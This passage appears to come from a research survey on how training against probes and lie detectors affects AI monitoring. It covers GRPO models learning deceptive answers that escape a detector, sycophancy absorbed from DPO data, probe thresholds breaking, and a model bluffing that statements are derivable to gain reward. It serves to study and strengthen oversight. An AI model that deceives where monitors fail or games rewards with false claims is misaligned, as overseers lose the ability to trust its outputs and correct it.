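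Another option is to refit the probe on the trained model. In the arithmetic experiment, a new linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 even where the original had almost failed. In the harmfulness experiments, refitting restored the AUROC to about its earlier level. The information was still in the activations, but the original probe could no longer detect it reliably.

Refitting needs new labelled examples, which may be hard to find if bad behaviour is rare after training. Fel and colleagues built a small artificial network in which even frequent refitting of a linear constraint left information that a nonlinear probe could read but a linear one could not. A developer who tests only with linear probes might wrongly conclude that the property had disappeared.

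Freezing the scorer, as Prasad and colleagues did, prevents training from changing the activations that produce the score. It requires a second model to process every run during training, but not necessarily afterwards. In a test with one training run, the grading probes chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's. The model can still learn to write text that a frozen scorer overrates, as the moralising passages show.

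### Using the score only to label data

A developer can make training depend less directly on the monitor by using its score only to prepare training examples. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied when this leads to an honest model. The study used about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an assistant about recent problems, and the assistant either admits or denies an incident described in its instructions.

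Their detector was a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples. Simulated labellers then compared the two answers in each remaining example. They preferred an attractive lie to the truth unless the detector caught it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If $R_t$ is the value of the truthful answer and $R_d$ that of the deceptive one, the chance that a labeller chose the truth was

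$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}$$

By this formula, labellers chose an undetected lie 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match its own values.)

If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie is worth $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ on average, which exceeds the value of the truth only when $t$ is below one third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, a model that lied at random should therefore gain nothing from lying, but a model that learns which lies escape detection may still gain.

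The results depended on the training algorithm. DPO uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and models trained with it gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. GRPO uses answers the model generates during training, so training can find the ones that earn a high reward. GRPO models were mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, but gave deceptive answers over 85% of the time when it caught fewer than about 70%. One GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies gave 8% deceptive answers, compared with 93% for one whose detector caught 57%.

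Keeping the model close to its starting point also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were deceptive and undetected. The starting model had already been trained to be honest, so staying close to it would not help a developer whose starting model was dishonest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large reasoning models can be trained with such a strong restriction, since current methods use ever smaller values of $\beta$.

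Lowering the detector's threshold may be a practical way to reach the safer range. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% at 1%. In this dataset, experts would then review roughly 600 truthful answers instead of 60. During labelling, a false alarm only adds a review, whereas at run time it may interrupt a user.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm such as DPO that doesn't explore, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. They tested only one dataset and did not measure the quality of the answers, so the effect on capability is unknown. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, which is a reason to be cautious about more capable systems.

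### When no single example looks bad

Filtering can fail even with a good probe, because a model may learn a trait from a dataset in which hardly any example displays it. Fel and colleagues studied this in OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO. They measured sycophancy by asking a factual question, telling the model that its answer was wrong and counting how often it changed the answer. (A model whose first answer really was wrong may be right to change it.)

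A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training pairs to contain a sycophantic answer, and more of those answers were rejected than preferred. Removing 30,000 pairs with high probe scores reduced sycophancy only slightly. The likely explanation is that the preferred answers came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small, much less sycophantic one, so OLMo also picked up the large model's tendency to agree when it learned the difference between them.

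The researchers therefore penalised the model for relying on sycophancy when it preferred one answer to another. Let $m(h)$ be the strength of the preference as a function of the activation, and $v$ the direction for sycophancy. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big[(\nabla m(h)\cdot v)\,(h\cdot v)\big]^2$$

The first factor measures how much the preference would change if the activation moved along $v$, and the second measures how far the activation already lies along $v$. If one unit of movement changes the preference by 0.5 and the activation lies 4 units along $v$, sycophancy contributes about 2 to the preference, and the penalty is $4\lambda$. The model can still recognise flattery without penalty if doing so doesn't affect the preference.

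In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, this kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving most of the improvement on six benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering, reward penalties and a lower learning rate also reduced sycophancy, but the model lost much of what it had learned from DPO. The original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly.

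The penalty doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working. Training can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the second factor, so that the model stops representing the property at the layer the probe reads. Fel and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier.

### Preventing a trait from forming

Preventative steering came from research on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if the program already supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise produce, the model doesn't have to learn it.

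Suppose a model has a reading of 1 along the direction for flattery, and a reading of 5 would best fit its new training data. Ordinary training would raise the reading to 5. If the program adds 4 during training, the activation is already at 5, so the data no longer push the model towards flattery. When the program stops adding 4, the reading returns to 1. If the program adds 6 instead, training may lower the model's own reading to −1, making it less inclined to praise than before, perhaps even where praise is deserved. Real models have many layers and overlapping traits, so the correction will rarely be this exact.

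The developer has to choose a suitable steering strength. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried strengths of 1 and 5, applied at every token, and used 5 because it worked better. In Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, preventative steering kept more of DPO's benefit for a given level of sycophancy than filtering or reward penalties did, but less than the reliance penalty did. Preventative steering adds no computation after release, unlike the run-time steering in the previous section. But the developer has to know in advance which trait the data might teach.

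### A probe can fail without being a target

Ordinary training can also make a monitor less reliable. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model could earn a small reward by claiming, without proof, that the statement followed. To earn the reward for claiming that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list.

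If the unproved claim earns a reward of 1, a valid list earns 1.04, and the model's lists are valid 77% of the time, an honest attempt at a list earns only 0.80 on average. Under rewards like these, the model learned to make the unproved claim instead, calling nearly every statement derivable, including those that were not.

Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They used it only to read the trained models, never in the reward. In the ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on puzzles with two-level proofs, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented the distinction even though they had stopped reporting it.

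However, the probe's original threshold no longer worked. It classified 55 to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the models' false answers. Suppose, for example, that underivable puzzles originally score −3 and derivable ones 3, with a threshold at 0. If training moves these scores to 1 and 5, the probe still ranks every pair correctly, but both kinds of puzzle are now above the threshold. In the models that stayed honest or recovered, the original threshold was right 91 to 99.6% of the time.

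A developer who keeps a probe out of training therefore still needs to check its threshold on fresh labelled examples after every major round of training. A high AUROC does not show that the threshold still works. The evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters and an artificial task, but the check is simple and is probably sensible for larger models too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

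OpenAI says in its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that it can continue to monitor the chain of thought. It also says that some reward systems accidentally graded the chain of thought, which affected some released models. OpenAI has corrected those systems and found no clear evidence that its models had become harder to monitor. That is reassuring, but how much depends on how small a decline its tests could have detected.

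Anthropic has a separate monitor that looks for reward hacking in its training data. According to Diario TI, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it does not train its models against this monitor.

OpenAI's statement covers written reasoning and Anthropic's covers one monitor, so neither is a general rule against training on a probe's score. The accidental grading also shows that a policy isn't enough. A developer has to check whether any component of the reward uses a monitor's output or the text the monitor reads.
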